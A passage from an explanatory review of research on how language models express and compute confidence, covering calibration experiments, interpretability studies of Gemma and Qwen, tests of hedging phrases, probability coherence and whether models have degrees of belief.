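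Their test, CalibratedMath, has 21 kinds of arithmetic problem, subdivided by the number of digits and how the numbers are written. The researchers trained GPT-3 on about 10,000 examples, mostly addition and subtraction. Each example contained a question, GPT-3's own answer and a target confidence, which was GPT-3's accuracy on questions of that type. If GPT-3 got 19% of one type right, the target confidence in every example of that type was 19%.

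They then tested the trained model on two new sets of questions. The first had multiplication, division and related problems, and the second had questions with several right answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208". GPT-3's median accuracy was 21% on the training questions but 65% on the second set, so a model that repeated its training confidence would have stated far too little confidence on that set. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better.

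| | Several right answers | Multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence after training | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| The same number every time | 0.341 | 0.153 |

Stated confidence did much better than the alternatives on questions with several right answers, although it was still too low. On multiplication and division, it did no better than a fixed number and worse than token probability.

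One version of the experiment is especially hard to explain as copying. GPT-3 learned to express five levels of confidence as "john", "sam", "matt", "dan" and "tom" instead of as numbers. People don't use these names to express confidence, so GPT-3 can't have learned the scale from how they write. The names worked very slightly better than words running from "lowest" to "highest".

Lin and colleagues also checked whether simple rules, such as low confidence for long numbers, could explain the results. A statistical model given only the number of digits, the operation and the number format did worse than GPT-3 on both sets. On the questions with several right answers, however, it scored 0.297 and GPT-3 scored 0.290, where lower is better. That gap means little, because the paper gives GPT-3 a score of 0.220 in another comparison.

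With 50 examples in its prompt and no extra training, GPT-3 was almost as well calibrated as the version trained on thousands. Fifty examples cover only a small fraction of the question types, so Lin and colleagues argue that GPT-3 already had internal features related to its likely errors, and that the examples showed it what to report.

But the training did not require GPT-3 to judge individual answers. Every question of one type had the same target confidence, whether GPT-3's answer was right or wrong. GPT-3 could do well by learning which types of question it tended to fail, and an outside observer with the same data could learn that too. The experiment is good evidence that GPT-3 was not copying people's confidence, but weaker evidence that it was using anything about the answer it had just given.

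### When a model forms its confidence

Researchers can get more direct evidence by changing a model's internal activity and measuring the effect on its stated confidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments of this kind, mainly on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The prompt contained a trivia question, the answer Gemma had given earlier, a line break, and an instruction to choose one of ten ratings, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without reasoning. It ended with a colon, after which Gemma wrote its rating.

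Kumaran and colleagues describe two hypotheses about when Gemma computes its confidence. Under the just-in-time hypothesis, Gemma computes it from the question and answer only at the final colon, after the prompt has asked for a rating. Under the cached retrieval hypothesis, Gemma evaluates the answer as soon as it is complete, stores the result and retrieves it when asked.

The line break after the answer can separate the two hypotheses. A language model's activity at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so at the line break nothing has yet asked Gemma for a rating. If the activity there already contains a level of confidence, Gemma didn't compute it in response to the request. (The prompt did begin by announcing a question and an answer that the model had previously given, which might have hinted that some kind of review was coming.)

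The researchers first tried *steering*. They compared Gemma's activity on high-confidence and low-confidence answers, then used the difference to push its activity toward one or the other. Pushing at the line break raised or lowered the rating, most strongly around layers 21 to 25 of Gemma's 62 layers. Pushing at the final colon worked best around layers 30 to 35. Pushing at the token just after the line break did nothing.

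The researchers then used *patching*, which means damaging a model's processing and then repairing one part of it. When they replaced the answer's tokens with an average over other answers, Gemma's confidence rating fell to the lowest level. Restoring the original activity at the line break in a single layer recovered about 24% of the lost confidence, while the same repair one token later recovered none.

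Steering and patching might also have worked if the line break stored only a copy of the answer and no level of confidence. *Swapping* tests this by moving the line-break activity from one question to another. Gemma's rating of a confident answer fell when the activity came from a doubtful one, although the question and answer in the prompt had not changed. Activity from another confident answer had much less effect.

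*Attention blocking* stops one token's processing from drawing on another's. Blocking the final colon from drawing on the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking it from an irrelevant token. With a shortened prompt, blocking the colon from the line break changed about 21%. Blocking the line break from the answer changed about 20%, and the effect appeared at earlier layers. The information therefore seems to pass from the answer to the line break and then to the colon, as cached retrieval predicts.

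These effects are modest. Nearly four in five ratings stayed the same when the researchers blocked the direct route from the line break. With the full instructions, blocking that route made no difference, apparently because the information could also travel through the hundred or more tokens in between. Kumaran and colleagues regard cached retrieval as the main mechanism but not the only one. They found similar results in a smaller model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and in most of their experiments on Magistral Small, which reasons before answering. In Magistral, replacing the activity at the line break with an average changed nothing, probably because the reasoning text also carried information about confidence.

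### More than the probability of the words

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether Gemma's stated confidence simply reflected how probable the words of its answer had been. They combined six summaries of the token probabilities, including the average, the lowest and the first. Together these explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence across questions. Adding the activity at the line break explained a further 38%.

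Kumaran and colleagues compare this to second-order accounts of human confidence, such as Fleming and Daw's, rather than to first-order accounts, in which one signal produces both the choice and the confidence. The activity just before Gemma's answer produces the probabilities for the answer's first word, but changing that activity had no effect on the rating. This also counts against a first-order account of Gemma.

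A separate evaluation isn't necessarily a better one. Gemma's ratings had a discrimination of 0.71 between right and wrong answers, compared with 0.75 for average token probability. Gemma also rated only its own answers in these experiments, so its ratings may reflect how well an answer fits a question, which an examiner can judge for anybody's answer. Testing whether a model has information specifically about itself requires comparing it with other models.

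### Knowing oneself and knowing what is hard

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) compared 20 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used six sets of questions covering general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. To measure confidence, they mostly asked yes-or-no questions of the form "Can you answer this without the context paragraph?", telling the model that a helpful paragraph existed but not showing it. In another version, they asked a model that had already answered correctly with full information whether it could have done so with less.

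On factual questions, the models' judgements largely followed a shared scale of difficulty. Suppose two models rank 100 questions in the same order, but one answers yes to the easiest 80 and the other to the easiest 50. They disagree about 30 questions, and the first model answers yes to all of them. Real models came fairly close to this pattern, with one scale accounting for about 55% of the variation on general knowledge. On mathematics and programming there was no such scale, and the statistical method's assumptions didn't hold.

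On general knowledge, a question's place on the shared scale had a correlation of 0.59 with how well the models did. The correlation was only 0.23 for the questions that mattered most, which were those that divided the models.

To look for knowledge specific to each model, Moran and Whiting measured *pairwise calibration*, which is how well a difference in confidence between two models predicts a difference in their performance. For example, models A and B might each say they can answer two of four questions, with exactly one model getting each question right.

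| Question | Model that says it can answer | Model that is right, if both know themselves | Model that is right, if neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | A |
| 2 | A | A | B |
| 3 | B | B | A |
| 4 | B | B | B |

Pairwise calibration is the rank correlation (Kendall's tau), across questions, between two models' difference in confidence and their difference in correctness. It is 1 if each model's confidence tracks its own ability perfectly, so that the more confident model is right every time, and 0 if neither model's confidence does, so that the more confident one is right only half the time. The measure can't detect accurate self-assessment that the models share. If A and B were both confident only on the same easy questions, got them right and failed all the others, each model's confidence would perfectly separate its right answers from its wrong ones, but there would be no differences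 between the models to predict.

The average for real pairs of models was 0.037 on general knowledge, 0.025 on olympiad mathematics and 0.072 on a set of competition problems. These values are larger than chance would produce, but they need not come from self-knowledge. A model that said no to every question and then refused to answer would look well calibrated beside any competent model. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar overall accuracy, the relationship disappeared except on the competition problems.

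The exception was pairs in which only one model had been trained to reason, where median pairwise calibration was 0.129. Pairs of two reasoning models showed no significant relationship. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often just solved it. Moran and Whiting don't count this as metacognition, which they define as assessing an ability without using it. But if a user only wants a reliable number, it is sensible for the model to try the problem first.

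They also chose a typical model for each set of questions, or two for general knowledge, and asked it about each question 20 times. In nearly every case, the average judgement of all the models predicted its success better than its own judgements did. On the competition problems, for example, the group's judgement of whether GPT-4o would succeed had a discrimination of 0.74, compared with 0.63 for GPT-4o's own. Averaging cancels out individual noise, so the same might happen with people. No people took part, and we don't know how high their pairwise calibration would be.

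The models' reasoning sometimes contained information that their final judgements didn't use. A simple classifier that used features of the question and counts of words such as "maybe" and "wait" predicted a Gemini model's success on legal questions with a discrimination of 0.79. The model's own judgements scored 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The comparison slightly favours the classifier, which had learned from examples with known results.

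### Whether these findings conflict

Kumaran and colleagues found an evaluation inside a model that goes beyond token probability, while Moran and Whiting found almost no knowledge specific to a model. Timing may partly explain the difference. In Gemma, the activity just before the answer contained much less information about the eventual rating than the activity just after it. A model predicting whether it can answer must therefore do so before that internal evaluation has formed. Moran and Whiting also posed a version of the question after an answer, but it was about a different, imaginary attempt with less information.

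Both findings could be true even if the timing were the same. Suppose ten teachers privately mark the same exam script. Each really assesses it, considering more than how fluently it reads, but they may all give it the same mark, and we could not learn the teachers' own strengths from the marks. Gemma's evaluation could likewise be a real assessment of an answer, made inside the model, that most similar models would also make.

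Pairwise calibration alone can't show whether confidence *after* answering involves self-knowledge. If the correct answer is "Paris", and A answers "Paris" while B answers "Rome", any competent judge will be more confident in A's answer, so the measure could be high even if neither model has self-knowledge. A better test would have each model rate the other's answers as well as its own. If B could judge A's answers as accurately as A could, A's confidence would be a good assessment but would show no special access to its own abilities.

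Some evidence suggests that models can have such access. Moran and Whiting cite a 2025 experiment by Binder and others in which models, after extra training, predicted their own behaviour better than outside observers could. But predicting one's own behaviour is different from judging whether one's answer is correct. A model could correctly predict that it will answer "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia while failing to detect the error.

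### What inflates stated confidence

Even if a model evaluates its answer well internally, the confidence it states might not match that evaluation. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that push its stated confidence too high. They studied two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on questions the models had got wrong. They replaced the wrong answer in the conversation with the right one, then asked the model how confident it was in that answer, as though it were its own. On some questions this made the model less confident, and they traced which components were responsible.

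The effect depended on a small part of each model. Removing 3,000 of Qwen's 527,743 internal connections eliminated 75% to 79% of its preference for high confidence numbers over low ones, and the figure for Llama was about 74%. Mostly the same components mattered across different sets of questions within each model.

Zhao and colleagues then tried other replacement answers in Qwen. Qwen's original answer to one question was that Henry Feilden, a politician, was an architect. The table shows how much each kind of replacement changed Qwen's preference for high numbers, averaged across all the questions.

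| Replacement | Example | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | politician | −8.50 |
| Right answer, reworded | political leader | −8.24 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 |
| Unrelated answer | board game | −8.68 |

All four replacements lowered confidence by about the same amount, and the same components were largely responsible. These components therefore raise Qwen's confidence in whatever answer it gave, right or wrong. Because the confidence depends on the model's own answer, it isn't simply copied from how people talk about the question, but it isn't an assessment of whether the answer is right either. Kumaran and colleagues point out that people have a similar bias towards options they have already chosen.

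Zhao and colleagues selected questions on which the right answer lowered confidence. On other questions, the right answer raised confidence, and the ten most important components were entirely different. So Qwen also seems to have a separate mechanism that responds to whether an answer is right, which would fit the evaluation found in Gemma. Neither paper shows how such an evaluation interacts with the components that inflate confidence.

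Weakening the components that inflate Llama's stated confidence reduced its expected calibration error on one set of trivia questions from 0.57 to 0.02. A slightly gentler correction left an error of 0.06 but gave a better Brier score (0.146 compared with 0.161), probably because the stronger correction removed some of the information about which answers were right. Fitting a simple formula to adjust Llama's stated confidence reduced the calibration error to 0.008 without changing the model, so the experiment is mainly useful for locating a cause of the inflation.

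### Whether trained confidence carries over

If a model has a single internal level of confidence, training it to report that level in one format should also improve its reports in another. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025) tested this with GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B. In one task, the model answered a question and stated its confidence as a number. In the other, it judged which of two questions it was more likely to answer correctly.

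To create training examples, they measured how often the model's answers to each question agreed. For the first task, they matched each level of agreement to its usual accuracy. If answers with 90% agreement were right 60% of the time, the model learned to say "60%". For the second task, it learned to choose the question with the higher agreement.

Training on single answers greatly improved stated confidence on new questions of the same kind. On grade-school mathematics, GPT-4.1-mini's calibration error fell from 0.75 to 0.04, and its discrimination rose from 0.53 to 0.76. Its accuracy hardly changed, so the improvement didn't come from answering more questions correctly. The gains were smaller on subjects outside the training, and calibration error rose from 0.10 to 0.18 on questions about common misconceptions.

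Training on one task didn't reliably help on the other. This table shows how well GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence in single answers separated correct answers from incorrect ones, on three subjects outside the training.

| | Misconceptions | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Trained on single answers | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Trained on comparing questions | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
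| Trained on both | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.66 |

Likewise, training on single answers did not make GPT-4.1-mini better at choosing the question on which its answers agreed more. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learned two separate routines. Training on both tasks improved GPT-4.1-mini at both. It also made Llama better at rating single answers, but slightly worse at comparing questions than training on comparisons alone did.

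This counts against the idea that the model has one level of confidence and only needs to learn how to express it. It doesn't show that stated confidence is imitation, because the training targets came from the model's own answers. Human metacognition is also partly task-specific, according to research that Steyvers and colleagues cite.

Another version of the experiment separates what the model learned about itself from what it learned from the answer key. The researchers trained GPT-4.1-mini to state its raw agreement, without converting it into accuracy. Discrimination was about as good as before, but calibration error on mathematics was 0.37 instead of 0.04. In Foster and Hart's terms, the model could learn to sort its answers from its own agreement alone, but to label them correctly it needed to know how often such answers were right.

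### Whether hedging words match anything inside

Most people never ask a chatbot for a percentage and instead see its confidence expressed in phrases like "I think" and "probably", which a model has had many chances to learn from people. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, tested whether such phrases matched the model's own uncertainty. If they match, a model that writes that Obama was "possibly born in 1961" should often give a different year when asked the same question again.

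Researchers had a separate model rate how decisive each claim in a model's answer sounded, from 0 to 1. They then scored how well this rating matched the support for the claim in 20 other sampled answers, with 1 meaning a perfect match. A model that always sounded certain would score about 0.5, because the researchers gave all levels of agreement equal weight. Without special instructions, the 16 models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54 over ten sets of questions. Many wrote without hedging even when their answers varied a lot.

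Asking the models to express uncertainty raised the averages only to between 0.50 and 0.62, using the best of several prompts for each model and set of questions. More elaborate prompts that told models to reflect on their own confidence helped further. Two methods meant to align confidence with accuracy made hedging match agreement much less closely. One lowered GPT-4o-mini's score on a set of trivia questions from 0.57 to 0.21.

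These scores depend on how decisive a phrase sounds to people, but a model might use "perhaps" in its own consistent way. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tests 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for this consistency. It calculates the average agreement for each phrase on one set of questions, then uses that average to predict the agreement for the same phrase on other sets. For example, if a model uses "I think" consistently and the phrase goes with 80% agreement on trivia questions, it should also go with about 80% on science questions.

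For GPT-5, these predictions were wrong by an average of 11 percentage points on new questions from the same set and 26 points on other sets. Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors were smaller, at 8 and 12 points, but its choice of phrase conveyed little because different phrases meant nearly the same thing in its answers.

Most models ranked phrases in a similar order across sets of questions, but Liu and Cohan had counted the absence of any hedge as a phrase. When they left it out, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. So whether these models hedge at all is more informative than which hedge they choose.

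Both experiments treat agreement among a model's answers as the measure of its actual confidence. If a model's wording instead depended on an evaluation like the one in Gemma, its hedging could accurately reflect that evaluation and still score badly on both tests, because a model can give the same answer every time and still evaluate it as doubtful.

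## Whether language models have degrees of belief

Gemma's ratings of its own answers seem to depend on an evaluation that forms inside the model before anyone asks for a rating. Whether such an evaluation could be a degree of belief depends partly on what a degree of belief is, and there are two main accounts of that.

### Two accounts of credence

The definition given earlier is the mentalist account, in which a degree of belief is a mental state that helps to explain what a person does. For example, someone takes an umbrella because she is 70% sure it will rain and she dislikes getting wet. If she had been only 5% sure, she would have left it at home.

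On the behaviourist account, which economists often use, a person's degree of belief is a number that an observer works out from her choices, and nothing in her head has to correspond to it. Frank Ramsey proposed in 1926 that degrees of belief could be derived from preferences, and Leonard Savage turned the idea into a full theory of decision in the 1950s. Suppose a friend must choose between a bet that pays a dollar if Fincher directed *Fight Club* and one that pays a dollar if a ball drawn at random from an urn of 100 is red. She bets on Fincher when 89 of the balls are red, but on the urn when 91 are, so her degree of belief that Fincher directed the film is about 0.9.

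Savage's theorem shows that if all of a person's preferences, taken together, meet certain conditions, she chooses as though she had exactly one set of credences and was maximising the average value of the outcomes, weighted by those credences. It doesn't describe how she makes her choices. One condition is that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. Another, the sure-thing principle, is that if she would prefer A to B after learning that it will rain, and also after learning that it won't, she prefers A to B before she learns either.

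A language model could therefore have credences in the behaviourist sense without any internal state resembling belief, as long as its choices were consistent enough. But it is hard to find choices that reveal a model's preferences. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that an experimenter can offer a model a bet, or promise to pay it according to its Brier score, but can't actually pay it. Nobody knows whether a model would care about money either. They also thought that models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs, though this is less of a problem now that models work as agents and make long series of decisions.

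Observing more of a model's choices helps identify its degrees of belief only if those choices are consistent with one another. In the answer-or-pass experiment described earlier, models often passed on questions where they had stated high confidence, so no single credence explains both their stated confidence and their choice.

On the mentalist account, a language model has degrees of belief only if it has an internal state that is about a particular proposition, comes in degrees, and affects the model's output in roughly the way a credence affects a person's actions.

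### What researchers mean and what they have shown

Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to a language model generally mean it literally, as a claim about the model's mental states. They think it is plausible that models have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive. They also argue that even if models do have credences, current methods may not measure them.

To support the claim about meaning, Keeling and Street reject two other interpretations of sentences like "The model is 75% confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club*." The first is that the sentence is shorthand for a claim about which words are likely to come next. They reject this because researchers attribute confidence in propositions about films and much else, and few of these propositions are about words. The second is that researchers can get a well-calibrated number out of the model, whatever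 produces it. They reject this because researchers typically say they want *honest* models, which report their own confidence accurately, and a model can only do that if it has some confidence to report.

This argument relies on the aims stated in a few papers, and Keeling and Street accept that some researchers may mean something else. Someone who uses semantic entropy to flag likely errors, for example, does not need models to have credences.

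Keeling and Street set aside what models say about themselves when considering whether models have credences, or degrees of belief, because a system trained to mimic human text might say the same things without having any. They turn to what models can do. A model can move around a simulated environment by giving text commands and then describe its layout. Degrees of confidence about where things are might explain this ability, but so might statistical patterns in language.

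Better evidence comes from *probes*, small separate programs trained to read information from a model's internal activity. Probes can predict better than chance whether a statement the model is processing is true, so the model's internal states carry information about truth. Keeling and Street point out that this doesn't make those states beliefs. A probe would work equally well on a model with desires whose strength happened to correlate with the truth. A state that only marked statements as true or false would also not be a credence, because credences come in degrees.

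### From "Yes" to a credence

Measuring a model's credences raises a separate problem, because its probabilities apply to tokens and credences apply to propositions. Keeling and Street look for a rule, which they call a bridge principle, that would convert one into the other. Suppose someone asks a model "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and it gives these probabilities for the next token:

| Yes | yes | No | no | probably | anything else |
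|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

Keeling and Street consider three rules, which give three different credences.

| Rule | Calculation | Credence |
|---|---|---|
| Simple: the probability of "Yes" | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Additive: all tokens that mean yes | 0.55 + 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Normalised: tokens that mean yes, as a share of those that mean yes or no | 0.70 / 0.83 | 0.84 |

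The simple rule fails because it ignores "yes", which means the same as "Yes". The additive rule corrects this by grouping answers by meaning, as semantic confidence does. But it gives a credence of only 0.13 to the proposition that Fincher did *not* direct the film, and the two credences add up to 0.83 instead of 1.

The normalised rule makes them add up to 1 by leaving out every token that means neither yes nor no. Leaving out irrelevant words such as "triangle" is reasonable, but the rule also leaves out "probably", which expresses an attitude to the question just as "Yes" does.

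Keeling and Street see no obvious way to combine the probability of a word with the degree of confidence the word expresses. Counting "probably" as 70% of a yes gives a credence of (0.70 + 0.7 × 0.12) / 0.95, or 0.83, which is almost the same as before. But this method gives a credence of 0.7 both to a model that always answers "probably" and to one that answers "Yes" 70% of the time and "No" 30% of the time, although only the first ever expresses moderate confidence.

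It is also unclear why a model's chance of saying "Yes" should equal a credence. A person who is 70% sure that Fincher directed the film will normally say yes every time if they have to answer yes or no. Keeling and Street note that nobody has explained why the frequencies of a model's answers should reveal its credences. Nakkiran and colleagues' theory of semantic calibration explains why those frequencies might match a base model's accuracy, but frequencies can match accuracy without being degrees of belief.

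The numbers also depend on the temperature and the sampling method, which the user chooses. If the probabilities in the example are for a temperature of 1, the normalised rule gives 0.97 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.70 at 2, although the model's credence presumably hasn't changed. Keeling and Street's remedy is to sample without restrictions at the training temperature.

They have no similar solution for rewording. "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?" means the same as the original question but can produce different probabilities. Choosing either wording as the basis for a rule would be arbitrary.

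### Whether people are any easier to measure

Some of these objections also apply to people. A model may write "75%" on one occasion and "90%" on another, but people's reports also vary. Keeling and Street suggest that a person's credence disposes her to report numbers near it, so a set of reports could reveal her credence even if a single report can't. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that both models' and people's repeated judgements varied most when their average was near the middle of the scale and least when it was near either end.

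Psychologists have explained such variation without giving up the idea that people have credences. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) describes two such theories. In one, people have coherent probabilities, but noise distorts their reports. In the other, people estimate each probability from a small sample of memories, so different samples give different estimates.

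Rewording also changes people's probability judgements, but few would conclude from this that people have no beliefs about the events in question. According to Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's support theory, people think an event more likely when its description lists the ways it could happen. For example, they might give a higher probability to "the train will be late because of the weather, a signal fault or something else" than to "the train will be late".

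The objections to the bridge rules apply less easily to people, because nobody measures a person's credence by her chance of saying "yes". We can also compare what she says with how she bets and acts, and we already have good reason to think she has beliefs. We can average a thermometer's slightly varying readings because we know there is a temperature to measure, but we don't yet know whether a language model has a credence to measure.

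### Four conditions for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for beliefs inside the model, where researchers can read and change every number, which they can't do with a brain. They argue that the better an internal representation meets four conditions, the more it is like a belief.

- **Accuracy.** It is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs. Someone interpreting an unknown language similarly starts by assuming that its speakers are right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining.
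- **Coherence.** It roughly obeys logic and the laws of probability, and it stays the same when someone rewords a statement without changing its meaning.
- **Uniformity.** It works in the same way across subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use.** The model relies on it to decide what to write.

The accuracy of probes is easy to overestimate. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes that classified statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" as true or false with over 80% accuracy. When they added statements such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on one set of common facts fell to between 40% and 60%, about as good as guessing. The probes had picked up a property that correlated with truth in the original statements. Many properties correlate with truth, including being easy to check online and being believed by most Westerners.

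There is less evidence on uniformity, and it is older. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the pattern of activity that distinguished true from false statements sometimes differed between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein call this weak evidence against uniformity. GPT-4.1-mini's separate routines for rating answers and comparing questions also suggest a lack of uniformity, although people's metacognition is partly task-specific too. Herrmann and Levinstein include uniformity largely for practical reasons. A model that tracked truth differently in each subject might have beliefs in some sense, but researchers would struggle to read them.

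### Whether models obey the laws of probability

Researchers have tested coherence much more, because they can do so without knowing the right answers. If a model gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and a 60% chance of no rain, its probabilities are incoherent whether or not it rains.

In early tests, Zhu and Griffiths combined models' probabilities for related events in ways that would give zero if the probabilities were consistent. The results deviated from zero systematically, much as they do for human judgements. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) shows the results for GPT-4 and people side by side.

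Some newer models are more coherent than people. Imannezhad and colleagues gave GPT-5 questions that Americans had answered shortly before the 2020 presidential election, such as how likely Joe Biden was to win Ohio, or both Ohio and Missouri. They had it answer as 553 people matched to real participants by age, sex, education and region. Some participants gave winning both states a higher probability than winning even the easier one. GPT-5 never did this, though it sometimes gave winning both a higher probability than winning the harder one. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite almost always added up to 100%, while people's often did not. *OptimismBench* (2026) found no errors like those about Ohio and Missouri in three of five recent models on its English questions, and the worst of the five made them 10% of the time.

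GPT-5's coherence makes it a worse copy of human confidence. It doesn't count against its having credences, since people have them despite being incoherent.

A broader test measures how much money someone could make from a model's inconsistencies with a Dutch book, a set of bets that is sure to win and is possible only when the probabilities are incoherent. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models for the probability that a stock's next daily return would fall in various ranges. In one case, a model gave 0.4000 to one range, 0.3833 to the next and 0.8167 to the two combined, although the separate probabilities add up to only 0.7833. Someone who bought a third of a unit of each separate bet at these prices and sold a third of a unit of the combined bet would make a third of the gap, about 0.011, whatever the stock did, because the payouts cancel.

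This profit also measures how far the probabilities are from being coherent. A maximum profit of 0.011 means we could make them all coherent by changing each by at most 1.1 percentage points. The maximum profit averaged 0.002 for the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, and 0.199 for the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2. The models' accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216.

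Andrews and Sarkar then varied how they questioned GPT-OSS-120B. Averaging its answers over five attempts made them only slightly more coherent, because 95% of them were the same every time. The theory that people report coherent probabilities with added noise therefore doesn't explain this model's errors. Irrelevant remarks made its answers less coherent, sometimes by a factor of about ten. One of the most harmful was "I'm feeling really optimistic about this", but even "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" had an effect.

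When GPT-OSS-120B answered all 14 questions about a stock together, its incoherence almost disappeared. This suggests that the model can produce a consistent set of probabilities when given the questions together, but doesn't use such a set when it answers them one at a time. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) similarly argues that consistency across separate chats would suggest that one set of probabilities underlies all of a model's answers, while consistency within a single chat supports a weaker conclusion. People are also more consistent when they can see an event and its opposite together, although Imannezhad and colleagues cite evidence that some are inconsistent even then.

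The best recent models give nearly consistent probabilities across separate chats, at least when the prompt contains all the relevant information. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested whether models' probabilities follow the law of total probability. Suppose a model thinks there is a 70% chance that a news source is careful, and that a claim is 90% likely to be true if the source is careful and 40% likely if it is careless. Its probability for the claim should then be 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 75%. Potash asked for each of these probabilities in a separate conversation. The direct answers differed from the calculated ones by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5.

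The other five models were less consistent, for different reasons. GLM 5.3's errors mostly changed when Potash reworded the questions, so averaging over wordings would reduce them. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 made errors that persisted across wordings. In every model, larger inconsistencies correlated with larger errors about the true probability.

These results show that some models can calculate coherent probabilities from evidence they are given, often after hundreds of words of reasoning. A person could do the same on paper for a news source she had never thought about. Li, He and Li (2026) also point out, in *Beyond Calibration*, that a system could give each of three labels a 1/3 probability of being right and a 2/3 probability of being wrong, which would be perfectly coherent but tell us nothing about which label was right.

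Li and colleagues also conclude that incoherence in a model's probabilities comes partly from the method of measurement. They asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 1, but the sum was off by an average of 0.293 when the researchers used token probabilities and 0.122 when the model stated its probabilities. The token probabilities mostly added up to less than 1, and in 196 of 480 pairs "no" was the more probable answer to both questions. The stated probabilities added up to more than 1 on average. If Qwen has a credence about the label, at least one of the two methods measures it badly, as Keeling and Street feared.

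These tests all examine a model's outputs, but Herrmann and Levinstein's condition is about its internal states. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) used probes to estimate probabilities from models' internal activity. The estimates were rarely exactly coherent but usually needed only modest changes to become so. The paper treats them as estimates of how strongly the model's internal representations support a claim, without assuming that the model has one definite set of credences.

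If a model's probabilities are coherent only while it plays one character, the credences may belong more to that character than to the model. Andrews's earlier paper, *Revealed Rationality* (2026), recommends giving a model a fixed role, such as weather forecaster, and testing coherence only within that role. In an experiment described earlier, models stated higher confidence as an "expert" than as a "layman".

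### Whether models act on their confidence

Herrmann and Levinstein's last condition, use, comes closest to the mentalist idea that credences help cause behaviour. They suggest testing for use by changing a model's internal state. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone who wants to stay dry. If researchers shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true towards false, and it then recommends a newspaper instead, it was probably relying on that representation.

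There were few such tests in 2024. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger one. The paper, which shares several authors with the study of Gemma's line breaks, examines whether a model's confidence affects its decision to answer a question or abstain. The experiment had four phases and used 1,000 hard factual questions, each with four options.

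In the first phase, the models had to answer every question. The researchers recorded the token probability of each chosen option, calibrated on other questions, and asked the models to rate their confidence in their answers.

In the second phase, the models could abstain as a fifth option. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and answered 69.1% of the rest correctly, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer every question. It was more likely to abstain when its confidence in the first phase was lower, and it abstained about half the time when that confidence was 77%. Confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty, its subject matter or how easily a search could find relevant information, though many of the model's decisions remained unexplained.

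In the third phase, the researchers used steering to raise or lower the confidence of Gemma 3 27B on 500 of the questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of these questions without steering, on 66.5% when they lowered its confidence as far as they could, and on 7.0% when they raised it as far as they could.

Kumaran and colleagues estimate that about 67% of this effect came from changes in confidence and 26% from a change in how readily Gemma abstained at a given level of confidence. The 67% is hard to interpret because their measure of confidence included the probability of the abstain option, and Gemma abstained whenever that option was the most probable. A fall in that probability is therefore almost the same thing as a fall in abstention.

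The steering raises a similar problem. The researchers defined a confident case as one where the best answer was much more probable than abstaining, so they may have changed Gemma's willingness to answer instead of its belief about which answer was right. They also steered Gemma in the same direction on every question, whereas a credence is about one proposition. A drug that made people bolder about everything would also make them abstain less, without giving them any particular belief.

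The fourth phase helps to separate confidence from willingness to answer. The researchers told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more as the threshold rose, and at any given threshold it abstained more on questions where its confidence in the first phase had been lower. The threshold and first-phase confidence had effects of about the same size. In decision theory, a person's actions similarly depend on how likely she thinks success is and how likely it has to be to make the risk worthwhile.

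GPT-4o did not follow the instruction closely. When its confidence was 80%, it should have answered at any threshold below 80%, but it abstained half the time at a threshold of about 46%. Gemma hardly abstained until the researchers reworded the instructions, choosing the wording that worked best out of 20.

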